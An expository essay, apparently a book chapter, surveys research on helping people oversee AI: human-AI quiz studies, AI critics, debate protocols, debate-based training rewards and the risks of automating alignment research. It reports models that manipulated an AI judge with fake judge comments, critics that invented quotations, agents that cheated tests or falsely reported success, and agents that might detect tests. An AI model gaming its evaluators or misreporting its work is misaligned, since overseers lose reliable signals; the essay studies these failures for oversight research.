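A proof checker is more useful for judging simplicity, because anyone can delete part of a formal proof and run the checker again. If the shorter version passes, the deleted part was unnecessary. According to Hales, an AI system's formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions had about 500,000 lines, which later pruning reduced to about 200,000. Deleting parts of a formal proof is much safer than deleting code from an ordinary program, because the statement being proved contains the whole requirement, while code that seems useless may serve a requirement that nobody wrote down.

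Pruning does not show that no shorter proof exists, though. Also, mathematicians who call a proof simple often mean that it rests on few ideas. A proof of 10,000 lines that applies one idea many times may be simpler in this sense than a proof of 100 lines that combines twenty ideas, but only someone who can follow both proofs can tell.

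## Experiments that give the rater help

A proof checker is useful only after someone has written the requirement in a formal language, which is rarely possible for legal advice, a diagnosis or a research plan. For work like this, researchers have run experiments in which raters get help by questioning an AI model, reading criticism that a model has written, or following a debate between two models.

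The simplest alternative is to accept whatever the model says. If a model is right 75% of the time, a rater who always agrees with it will also be right 75% of the time, though they will never catch a mistake. Many kinds of help seem effective when compared with an unaided rater, but much less so when compared with this policy.

### Questioning one model

Bowman and colleagues let people talk to a chat assistant that often made mistakes, and the people decided for themselves what to believe. The participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the assistant and another 100 without it.

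| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Estimate for experts | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. They found sensible tactics, such as asking the model for a quotation from the story and then looking it up. Some asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the answers were consistent. But the model also made them overconfident. On exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, although they were right only 75% of the time. Each task had just four participants, and they saw the correct answer after each question, which real raters would not.

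Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these conversations in *Confirmation bias*. On exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Participants may also have sent more messages because the questions were harder, so this evidence is indirect.

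A rough calculation supports their suspicion. If people who scored 57% on four-option questions guessed whenever they did not know, they knew about 43% of the answers. If they had then accepted the model's answers to the rest, and 57% of those were right, they would have scored about 76%, almost exactly what they scored with the model's help. The same calculation for the stories gives 72%, but participants scored 77%, so they may have done more than defer to the model. They could check its quotations against the text.

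Answering what one knows and deferring to the model on the rest works only while the rater knows things the model does not. Recchia and colleagues therefore ran a study in which participants were unlikely to know such things. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two options, and the researchers chose the questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by always agreeing with the model.

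Each participant had one question that the model got wrong. Participants answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly (38%), and about 82% of the other questions. So for every 100 of the model's answers, they rejected about 13 right ones and only 9 wrong ones. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had given the right answer during the conversation, even though it had answered wrongly when the researchers asked. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Catching contradictions will stop working if models become consistent but still give wrong answers.

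Before talking to the model, half of the participants read two arguments it had written, one for each option. The arguments made them less inclined to follow the model. Talking to it typically multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about three, compared with about five for the other participants. They also did better on questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall they scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading both arguments may therefore help raters most when they most need it, on questions the model gets wrong.

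The overall result is consistent with a review of 106 experiments that Recchia and colleagues cite. In those experiments, people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

### Looking things up

Participants in that study had a median of seven minutes per question and could not use the web. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues removed both limits. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions in similar fields over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The freelancers first read an answer written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and knew that its answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of questions, suggested by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

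Participants who received the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so about 16 hours of research per person produced no better results than always agreeing with GPT-4. The suggestions may have been too weak to help, since experts thought only about 40% would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

During their research, the freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. This happened even when they stood to earn $15 for each correct answer. A person who weighs evidence correctly can still be misled in a particular case, but on average they should become less confident in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the freelancers' confidence grew whenever they confirmed any of an answer's claims. Most claims in a wrong answer can be true. If five out of six are true, a reader who checks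 three at random will miss the false one half the time and become more confident in the answer.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they too were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that reading the answer first holds back the best researchers, but a study with a larger group could easily test this.

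### AI critics

Christiano expected that a person could easily confirm a fault once an AI system had pointed it out. Researchers at OpenAI tested AI critics in 2022 and 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that criticism written by models helped people find flaws, first in summaries and later in model-written code. The 2022 work also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. The critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist.

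False alarms matter more when a larger share of the solutions are right. Suppose 90 of 100 solutions are right, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong solutions and 20% of the right ones. It will object to 8 wrong solutions and 18 right ones. A rater who believes every objection and approves the rest will judge 80 of the 100 solutions correctly, while a rater who ignores the critic and approves everything will judge 90 correctly. The critic may still be worth using, because only about 3% of the solutions it doesn't object to are wrong, compared with 10% of all solutions. That lower error rate helps a developer who can easily ask for another solution, but not a doctor who has to choose between two treatments today.

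A rater who could tell real faults from false alarms would avoid the trade-off. Elasky and colleagues studied when a judge can do this, using AI models in place of people. One model solved programming problems or abstract visual puzzles, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, in which a model defends the answer it believes and gets no reply.

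The critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of models, lowering the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs. In those pairs, it was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked solutions for itself much less often once it had the critic's opinion. Five pairs are too few to separate these two causes or to show that they apply generally. A single piece of criticism gave almost all of the benefit, and further exchanges added nothing measurable.

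A strong AI critic will usually know more than a novice, but a novice who cannot check its objections has to take them on trust. Developers also cannot assume that a model that solves problems well will be good at finding errors in other solutions. Recchia and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong programs, even for problems they could solve themselves.

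### Why debate might favour the truth

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the rater picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train models. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that models trained to win would learn to tell the truth.

Suppose, for example, that a debater claims 1,024 numbers add up to 50,000, and the rater has time to look at only one. The debater must state a subtotal for each half of the list. If the total is wrong, either the subtotals do not add up to it, which the rater can see, or at least one subtotal is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong subtotal, and the debater must split that half the same way. After ten rounds only one number is left, and the rater looks it up. A false claim always fails if the opponent picks correctly each time, while a true claim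 survives whatever the opponent picks.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes a general result of this kind that Irving and colleagues proved. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP.

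Debate could also help with the leap-year functions. A debater arguing against the short one could name the year 1900 and cite the rule for centuries. A rater who would not have thought to test 1900 would then know what to look up. But the argument for debate depends on disputes ending in something the rater can check. If the rater cannot look up the rule, the other debater can deny that it exists, and the rater is left with two confident claims.

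### Hidden texts and missing knowledge

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of the first experiments. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories they had no time to read. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. But when AI judges could see everything and knew less than the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

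In the experiments with hidden texts, debaters could help the judge simply by revealing the relevant passages. Elasky and colleagues point out that this advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text too. The successes are therefore encouraging for raters who lack evidence, but we can infer little from them about raters who lack knowledge.

Consultancy was also an easy method to beat. Researchers usually assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, however much it knew. An AI judge in one early experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used a better-calibrated judge in a follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, and found that training the debaters to win raised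 the judge's accuracy by four percentage points.

Open consultancy is harder to improve on, because a judge who always believes the consultant is as accurate as the model itself. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method helped people do better than open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

### Debates about COVID-19

Raters often have opinions before they hear any argument. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Earlier researchers had used scientific papers to establish which claims were true.

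In each session, a participant gave an initial verdict, spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and then gave a final verdict. GPT-4o played all the AI roles and had relevant sources to cite. Participants could ask it questions. Across 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Across 448 consultancies, in which the consultant argued for the right answer about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

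Participants sided with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. About half of those who started with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued against it. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Accuracy rose by about seven points after debate for both mainstream participants and sceptics, but for sceptics the advantage over consultancy could be due to chance.

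After debate, participants were still wrong about three times in ten, and those who felt most certain were overconfident. Anyone who trusted a model that was right more than 70% of the time would have done better. Rahman and colleagues also instructed AI judges to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, and these judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate.

### An experiment with 507 people

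In a larger study, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. For example, a person who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably choose the false statement about American policy on them in the 1970s. About half of the participants started with a false general belief of this kind.

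Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The study had 507 participants across five conditions. In the first, people read a debate and chose between the same two statements again. In the second, they read a debate and then chose between a different pair on the same topic. The third was consultancy. In the last two, people discussed the debate with others before giving a final answer.

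| Condition | Right before | Right after | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the increase in the first row was statistically significant. Its percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after. The debate clearly moved people towards the truth, although they started unusually low. It did not clearly leave them better than chance, because 92 people tossing coins would get 53 or more right fairly often. The final scores after debate and consultancy differ by only nine points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size.

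Highly confident people were right more often. In the first and fourth conditions combined, Carro and colleagues found that 61% of people had the right answer after the debate. The figure was 75% among those who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but they gave only about a quarter of the answers.

The statements may be flawed, since Carro and colleagues wrote them without having experts check them. The debaters also had no training in persuasion, so the experiment does not show what a model would do after searching for arguments that work on people.

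### Several judges

Carro and colleagues also calculated how small groups would have done by voting. A simple majority would have been right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest accuracy people reached in the study. This is roughly what independent mistakes would produce, since a majority of three people who are each right 61% of the time would be right about 66% of the time.

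Discussion added almost nothing to what people had learned from the debate. The researchers also tested panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They had given these AI judges true or false beliefs beforehand, so the panels started near chance. Judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree on one answer, discussion lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%.

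Panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Discussion helped when a panel of seven included different models with different invented backgrounds, but the experiment could not show which difference mattered. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, as human raters with the same misconception do.

AI judges without implanted beliefs gained little from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think that most of the judges already knew the relevant facts from their training, so debate could add little.

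### Debate compared with trust

Before the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the true statement about 85% of the time. A person who asked it which statement was true and believed the answer would therefore have done better than the best human groups, which reached 65.3% with help from two copies of a stronger model.

Besides being accurate on average, supervision should distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A rater who always trusts the model approves both equally, so training on this approval teaches the model nothing. Raters who read a debate provide some information about which answers are wrong.

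Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a group of raters judges a debate about each answer with 65.3% accuracy, whichever side the model favours. The group will reject about 7 of the 10 wrong answers, but also about 31 of the 90 right ones. An answer that loses its debate therefore still has an 83% chance of being right, so overruling the model would usually be a mistake.

The verdicts could still help a developer choose which answers an expert should check. About 17% of the answers that lost their debates would be wrong, compared with 6% of those that won. An expert who could check only a third of the answers would find almost twice as many errors by checking losing answers as by checking a random sample.

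### Faults that nobody can locate

The rater who checked the long sum relied on an opponent who always knew which subtotal was wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses the case in which neither debater knows. A dishonest debater may be able to break a false claim into many parts so that only one part is false and nobody can find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

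In their example, two debaters argue about whether a large number is prime. Suppose the number is the product of two large primes that nobody knows. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent may know from a standard test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors. If the rater cannot follow the test, the opponent has to challenge one of the claims at random and will probably pick a true one.

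The rater cannot solve this by rejecting every long argument in which nobody can find a weak point, because that would also reject correct arguments. For example, an honest debater arguing that a prime number is prime could divide the possible factors into the same 1,000 ranges.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules. One model, the prover, breaks the claim into parts, and another, the estimator, assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part whose probability it disputes, and the debate continues there. The estimator no longer has to find the false part. It can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor and still reject the claim that none of the 1,000 ranges contains one. The prover can gain only by finding a probability that is clearly wrong, which is hard when it cannot locate the factor.

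Under these rules, honesty is guaranteed to be the better strategy only if the honest prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. Many good arguments are not stable, because small doubts about each step can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If a proof has 1,000 steps that must all hold, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 37% chance of being right. It is unclear how often true claims on difficult subjects have stable arguments that a model could find.

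Guan and Hou tried the method and failed. They trained two copies of a language model with about a billion parameters, very small by current standards, to play prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The models exploited each other's weaknesses or settled into strategies that revealed nothing about the truth. Guan and Hou argue that the cause is not only the models' size but also a mismatch between the strategies that should win in theory and those the models learn in training, though a test with such a small model is weak evidence for this.

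### Debate as a training reward

The 2018 proposal was about training, but most experiments have used debaters with no training in debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) came closer to the proposal in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge did not know the correct answers, and its verdicts determined the reward.

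When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to manipulate the judge. The model claimed that problems were flawed, used authoritative language, and inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments. Meanwhile, the judge's own comments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The judge's approval kept rising while the solutions became less accurate.

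In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, whose reward rose the more often the judge rejected the solution. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded actual correctness. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training with debate went on. This is useful when nobody knows the right answers, because developers then cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and they should stop training. The judge could solve only about 67% of the problems, so its verdicts helped train a solver more accurate than the judge itself.

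Training did not make the critic honest. Kenton and colleagues told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it got no reward for agreeing, and by the end it almost always objected, sometimes to trivial ambiguities in the wording of a problem. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations, and the judge usually believed them. This judge was more reliable when the solver could reply.

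Without a limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues believe debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026), in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Developers could accept such a critic if they released only the solver, but the critic would be a poor tool for checking other work.

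All the judges in these training experiments were AI models, and every problem had a known answer that the researchers could use to measure progress. A human judge might notice impersonation at once but could still be swayed by length or confidence, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment were.

Kenton and colleagues also used the known answers to reward the critic for being correct. They first trained it to classify solutions as right or wrong, which it learned to do accurately. They then rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

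## Research whose conclusions cannot be tested before they are relied on

In the debate experiments, researchers could count the raters' mistakes because they already knew the answers. People who judge AI safety research often don't have known answers to check against, and they may discover a mistake only after a company has released the system the research concerns. AI agents now do some of this research. If they eventually do most of it, people will have to judge AI-written work about whether other AI systems are safe.

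*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, examines how this could go wrong. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps make the next one safe. Human researchers and the current agents study the next agent and estimate the probability that it is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The paper calls this estimate the overall safety assessment. If the risk looks low enough, the developer releases the new agent, which then helps assess its successor. People hand over more of the work with each generation.

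Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if no agent intends any harm, the research could produce a convincing assessment that is wrong. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The current agents could sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to make the next agent safe, though in that case the researchers would at least know it.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but some are still easy to judge. For example, people reliably recognise buses in photographs, though nobody can say exactly what makes a photograph show a bus. Bowkis and colleagues focus on fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

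Many conclusions in AI safety research arguably cannot be tested before they are relied on, because researchers cannot directly measure what they care about. It would be reckless to give a powerful AI system the chance to cause a disaster just to see whether it would. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models, and detectors that read a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how far the results apply to the system in use. Suppose an agent passes 10,000 honesty tests. The passes are easy to count, but it takes judgment to decide whether the agent would be as honest if it knew that nobody was testing it, and another 10,000 tests of the same kind would not settle that.

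Tasks that look well defined can also require judgement. An agent that searches another model for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up each test and how to interpret what the model does. If people judge these choices badly, agents trained on their verdicts will learn to make flawed choices, and the same people will tend to miss the flaws when they review the agents' work.

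### Why AI-made errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to catch fewer of AI agents' mistakes than of human researchers' mistakes, partly because developers train agents on human approval. The errors that remain after this training are mostly ones that people overlook, like the bugs in programs that had learned to pass simple tests.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so a reviewer would not look for them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the file name and behave well. A reviewer who thought of this could fix it in seconds. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognise a test from wording that looks ordinary to a person.

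Some safety arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow at all, and no proof checker exists for most of these arguments. Agents also produce research quickly, which pressures reviewers to skim. If agents also design the measures of safety, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that tries to improve scores on it.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems behave worse on harder work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures from spring 2026 for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a researcher's similar experience with agents on difficult tasks that are hard to check. The researcher expects far fewer problems when people work closely with an AI system on ordinary software.

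However, reviewers can see these errors, and the argument is about errors they miss. Bowkis and colleagues report no experiment comparing how often reviewers catch AI and human mistakes of equal importance. The closest evidence is Si and colleagues' study of research ideas, in which experts' ratings of AI ideas fell further than their ratings of human ideas once someone had carried out the ideas.

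### Combining evidence that shares a flaw

An overall assessment can be badly wrong even if each study behind it is as reliable as reported. Suppose three studies each find a new agent safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.1% of the time. But if all three assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that assumption fails 5% of the time and makes them all wrong when it does, then all three are wrong at least 5% of the time, or at least 50 times as often. Measuring each study's error rate separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each rate is still 10%. Adding more studies that share the assumption can't bring the chance that they are all wrong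 below 5%, whereas ten independent studies would all be wrong only once in ten billion times.

Agents are likely to share assumptions because they are often copies of one model. Human reviewers also share biases, and whole fields share methods. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on one theory of why AI agents behave as they do. A reviewer who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be overconfident if the theory is wrong.

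Comparing studies in pairs may not reveal that their errors are connected. Suppose three studies are each wrong 10% of the time, and any two are wrong together 1% of the time, as they would be if they were independent. All three could still be wrong together 1% of the time, which is ten times the rate for independent studies. Engineers can draw a network showing how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but it includes only the connections someone has thought of. An agent could instead pick out a few key papers for people to study closely, but those people would have to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

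One reader of the paper replied that people will know AI-made research contains mistakes and will give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands written by humans, and the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence.

A reviewer has to discount the whole body of AI-made studies, not just each paper, and that takes some idea of how much the studies have in common. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that an agent is safe and trusts these studies so little that each favourable one multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Ten such studies raise the odds to about 58 to 1, or 98% confidence, if the reviewer treats them as independent. But if they effectively repeat one study, the odds should rise only to 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

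Another reader compared the problem to pricing complex credit investments before 2008. Analysts had estimated the correlations between loans using data from a period when house prices had only risen. Their models fitted that data, and testing them on more data from the same period would not have exposed the error.

### Training on tasks that people can judge

Bowkis and colleagues examine two ways to train agents for work that people judge badly. One is to train them on related tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then design new ones well.

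Collin Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied a version of this in 2023 under the name weak-to-strong generalisation. A small model takes the place of the human rater, and a larger model learns from its answers, mistakes included. The large model may do better than its teacher if it already has the relevant knowledge and the teacher's answers mainly show it what the task is. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

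gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student is right 75% of the time after learning from the teacher's answers but would reach 80% with correct answers, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap between 60% and 80%.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap on a task of choosing the better of two chat answers. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

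The agents' methods carried over unevenly to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. When the researchers tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected that their simple scoring was part of the cause.

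Other researchers have trained models on easy problems with known answers and tested them on harder ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test data make such methods look better than they are. In those data, no feature is more prominent than whether a statement is true, right and wrong examples are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. Real data often lack these properties, so a model might, for instance, learn to recognise popular opinions instead of true ones. Canavan and colleagues built data sets that lacked each property in turn. No method they tried did reliably well on any of them, and combining methods recovered only part of the lost performance.

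The deeper difficulty is finding out whether a skill has carried over. Researchers know that a method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics because mathematics problems have answers they can check. To check an agent's judgement of safety evidence in the same way, they would need to be able to judge that evidence themselves. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either understand training well enough to predict what carries over or find better ways to evaluate the hard task.

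They also doubt that training on a growing range of checkable tasks will be enough. Writing is a fuzzy skill that AI systems have learned well, but people can judge writing and give useful feedback on it. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks where human feedback is unreliable.

### Learning without human labels

Developers could also try to avoid the raters' mistakes by not asking for their verdicts. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training examples, for instance by marking solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong. Their algorithm searches for labels that fit together. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and then repeats three steps:

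1. It picks an example and asks the model which label the other labels suggest.
2. It repairs any contradiction, such as two different answers to one question that are both marked true.
3. It keeps the change if the whole set now scores higher. Early in the search it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it does not get stuck.

The score is U = αP − I, where P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts the contradictions, and α sets the weight of P relative to I. Without I, the algorithm could score well by marking every answer true, because the labels would be perfectly predictable even though they would be useless.

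This method worked as well as training on correct labels for school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions. It worked better than training on crowdworkers' choices when the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two answers. It was right 80% of the time when identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, while five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

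The method works only if the model already has a clear concept of the quality being judged. One test used an invented person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but the model was asked only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes an explanation for why such methods succeed. Answers to which a model assigns high probability have a short description, so preferring them works like the penalty statisticians put on long theories. The explanation assumes that the model's original training captured the process that produces the data.

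Coherent answers can still be false. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, and claims about the aether would probably have been very predictable to a model trained on their writings. For the algorithm to work in safety research, the model would need a clear concept of sound evidence. If its concept of what persuades experts were clearer, the algorithm might produce labels based on that instead, and they would look just as coherent.

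### Splitting the judgement into parts

The other remedy is to divide a hard judgement into parts that people can judge, as debate does. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts will still be fuzzy. For example, a safety assessment might include deciding how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model is to whether the next agent is scheming. Experts may disagree about that even when they agree on all the experiment's results. Splitting the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of safety research. Wentworth's doubts about delegation also apply, since people who divide a problem badly may leave out the part that matters.

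Developers could choose and train judges more carefully, or have them deliberate in a structured way, but Bowkis and colleagues expect these measures to fall short. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five limits on human supervision: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited expertise, and difficulty reasoning about what would have happened in other circumstances. The last is a particular problem here because a judge has to imagine how a system would act in situations that nobody can safely create.

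Combining the parts is also hard. In the debate about a long sum, one wrong number was enough to refute the total, but a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on one another. Judges could get every part right and still reach an overconfident conclusion by treating the parts as independent. Existing debate methods do not solve this, and even on questions with definite answers they have helped human raters only modestly.

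Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could regularly condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. A second agent would try to predict the original research's conclusions from these studies alone, and the studies would score higher if its predictions were more accurate. This would leave less evidence to combine. But the score rewards a faithful summary, so the new studies could repeat a mistake shared by the original papers.

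An engineer who works on testing physical AI systems replied that part of the problem is more measurable than the paper implies. Testers can list the situations that matter, record how many their tests have covered, and check whether the system behaved acceptably in each. They can also search for kinds of situation missing from the list. The engineer accepted that these methods do not show whether the tests are relevant to alignment, and thought the hardest cases would be systems that change their behaviour because someone is measuring it.

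### Fields where results correct bad judgements

Scientists have often shared a mistaken belief and later corrected it. An experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the aether. Bowkis and colleagues think physics corrects its mistakes well because its hypotheses are easy to test. Psychology, where few results are conclusive, has corrected its mistakes less effectively.

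Feedback also has to be safe to obtain. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between safe tests and direct ones. Testing a drug in a laboratory dish harms nobody but may not predict its effect in a patient. Giving the drug to a patient is far more informative but could kill them. Trading systems can be tested in less dangerous stages. A developer can start with imaginary money, then move to a small real account and accept any losses as the price of learning.

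In research on making AI more capable, it may also be hard to tell whether an idea is good, but researchers can try it and see whether benchmark scores rise. If it fails, the company has lost time and money but can try another. The equivalent test for the safety of a superintelligent system would be to release it and see whether a catastrophe followed. If this difference persists, AI agents could speed up work on capabilities much more than work on safety.

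OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update, but the argument applies to safety failures that would leave no opportunity to withdraw the system. How much earlier experience helps with such failures depends partly on how different each generation is from the last. If capabilities grow in small steps, a dangerous tendency may first appear in a system too weak to do much damage. If they jump, tests on the weaker system may reveal little about the stronger one.

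### How much safety research people can evaluate

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) argues that people can evaluate enough alignment research to give safe automation of it a real chance. He distinguishes work that aims to improve a single score, experimental science, and conceptual research, which people can assess only by thinking and arguing about it. He thinks most current safety research is experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Their record is much weaker in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, where disagreements can last indefinitely.

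Carlsmith's immediate goal is AI that does safety research as well as the best human experts, and he thinks judging such work is substantially easier than judging the work of a superintelligence. Agents that had mastered experimental research could test thousands of ways to supervise conceptual research. He also expects companies to invest in evaluation because they need it to automate other valuable work.

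Carlsmith also suggests judging the source of the work, much as Goldman's novices judge experts. For an AI system, the evidence would come from its behavior on tasks people can check and from studying its internal workings. He concedes that this evidence may be weaker than what people have about their colleagues, since they often know that their colleagues are trying to do good work.

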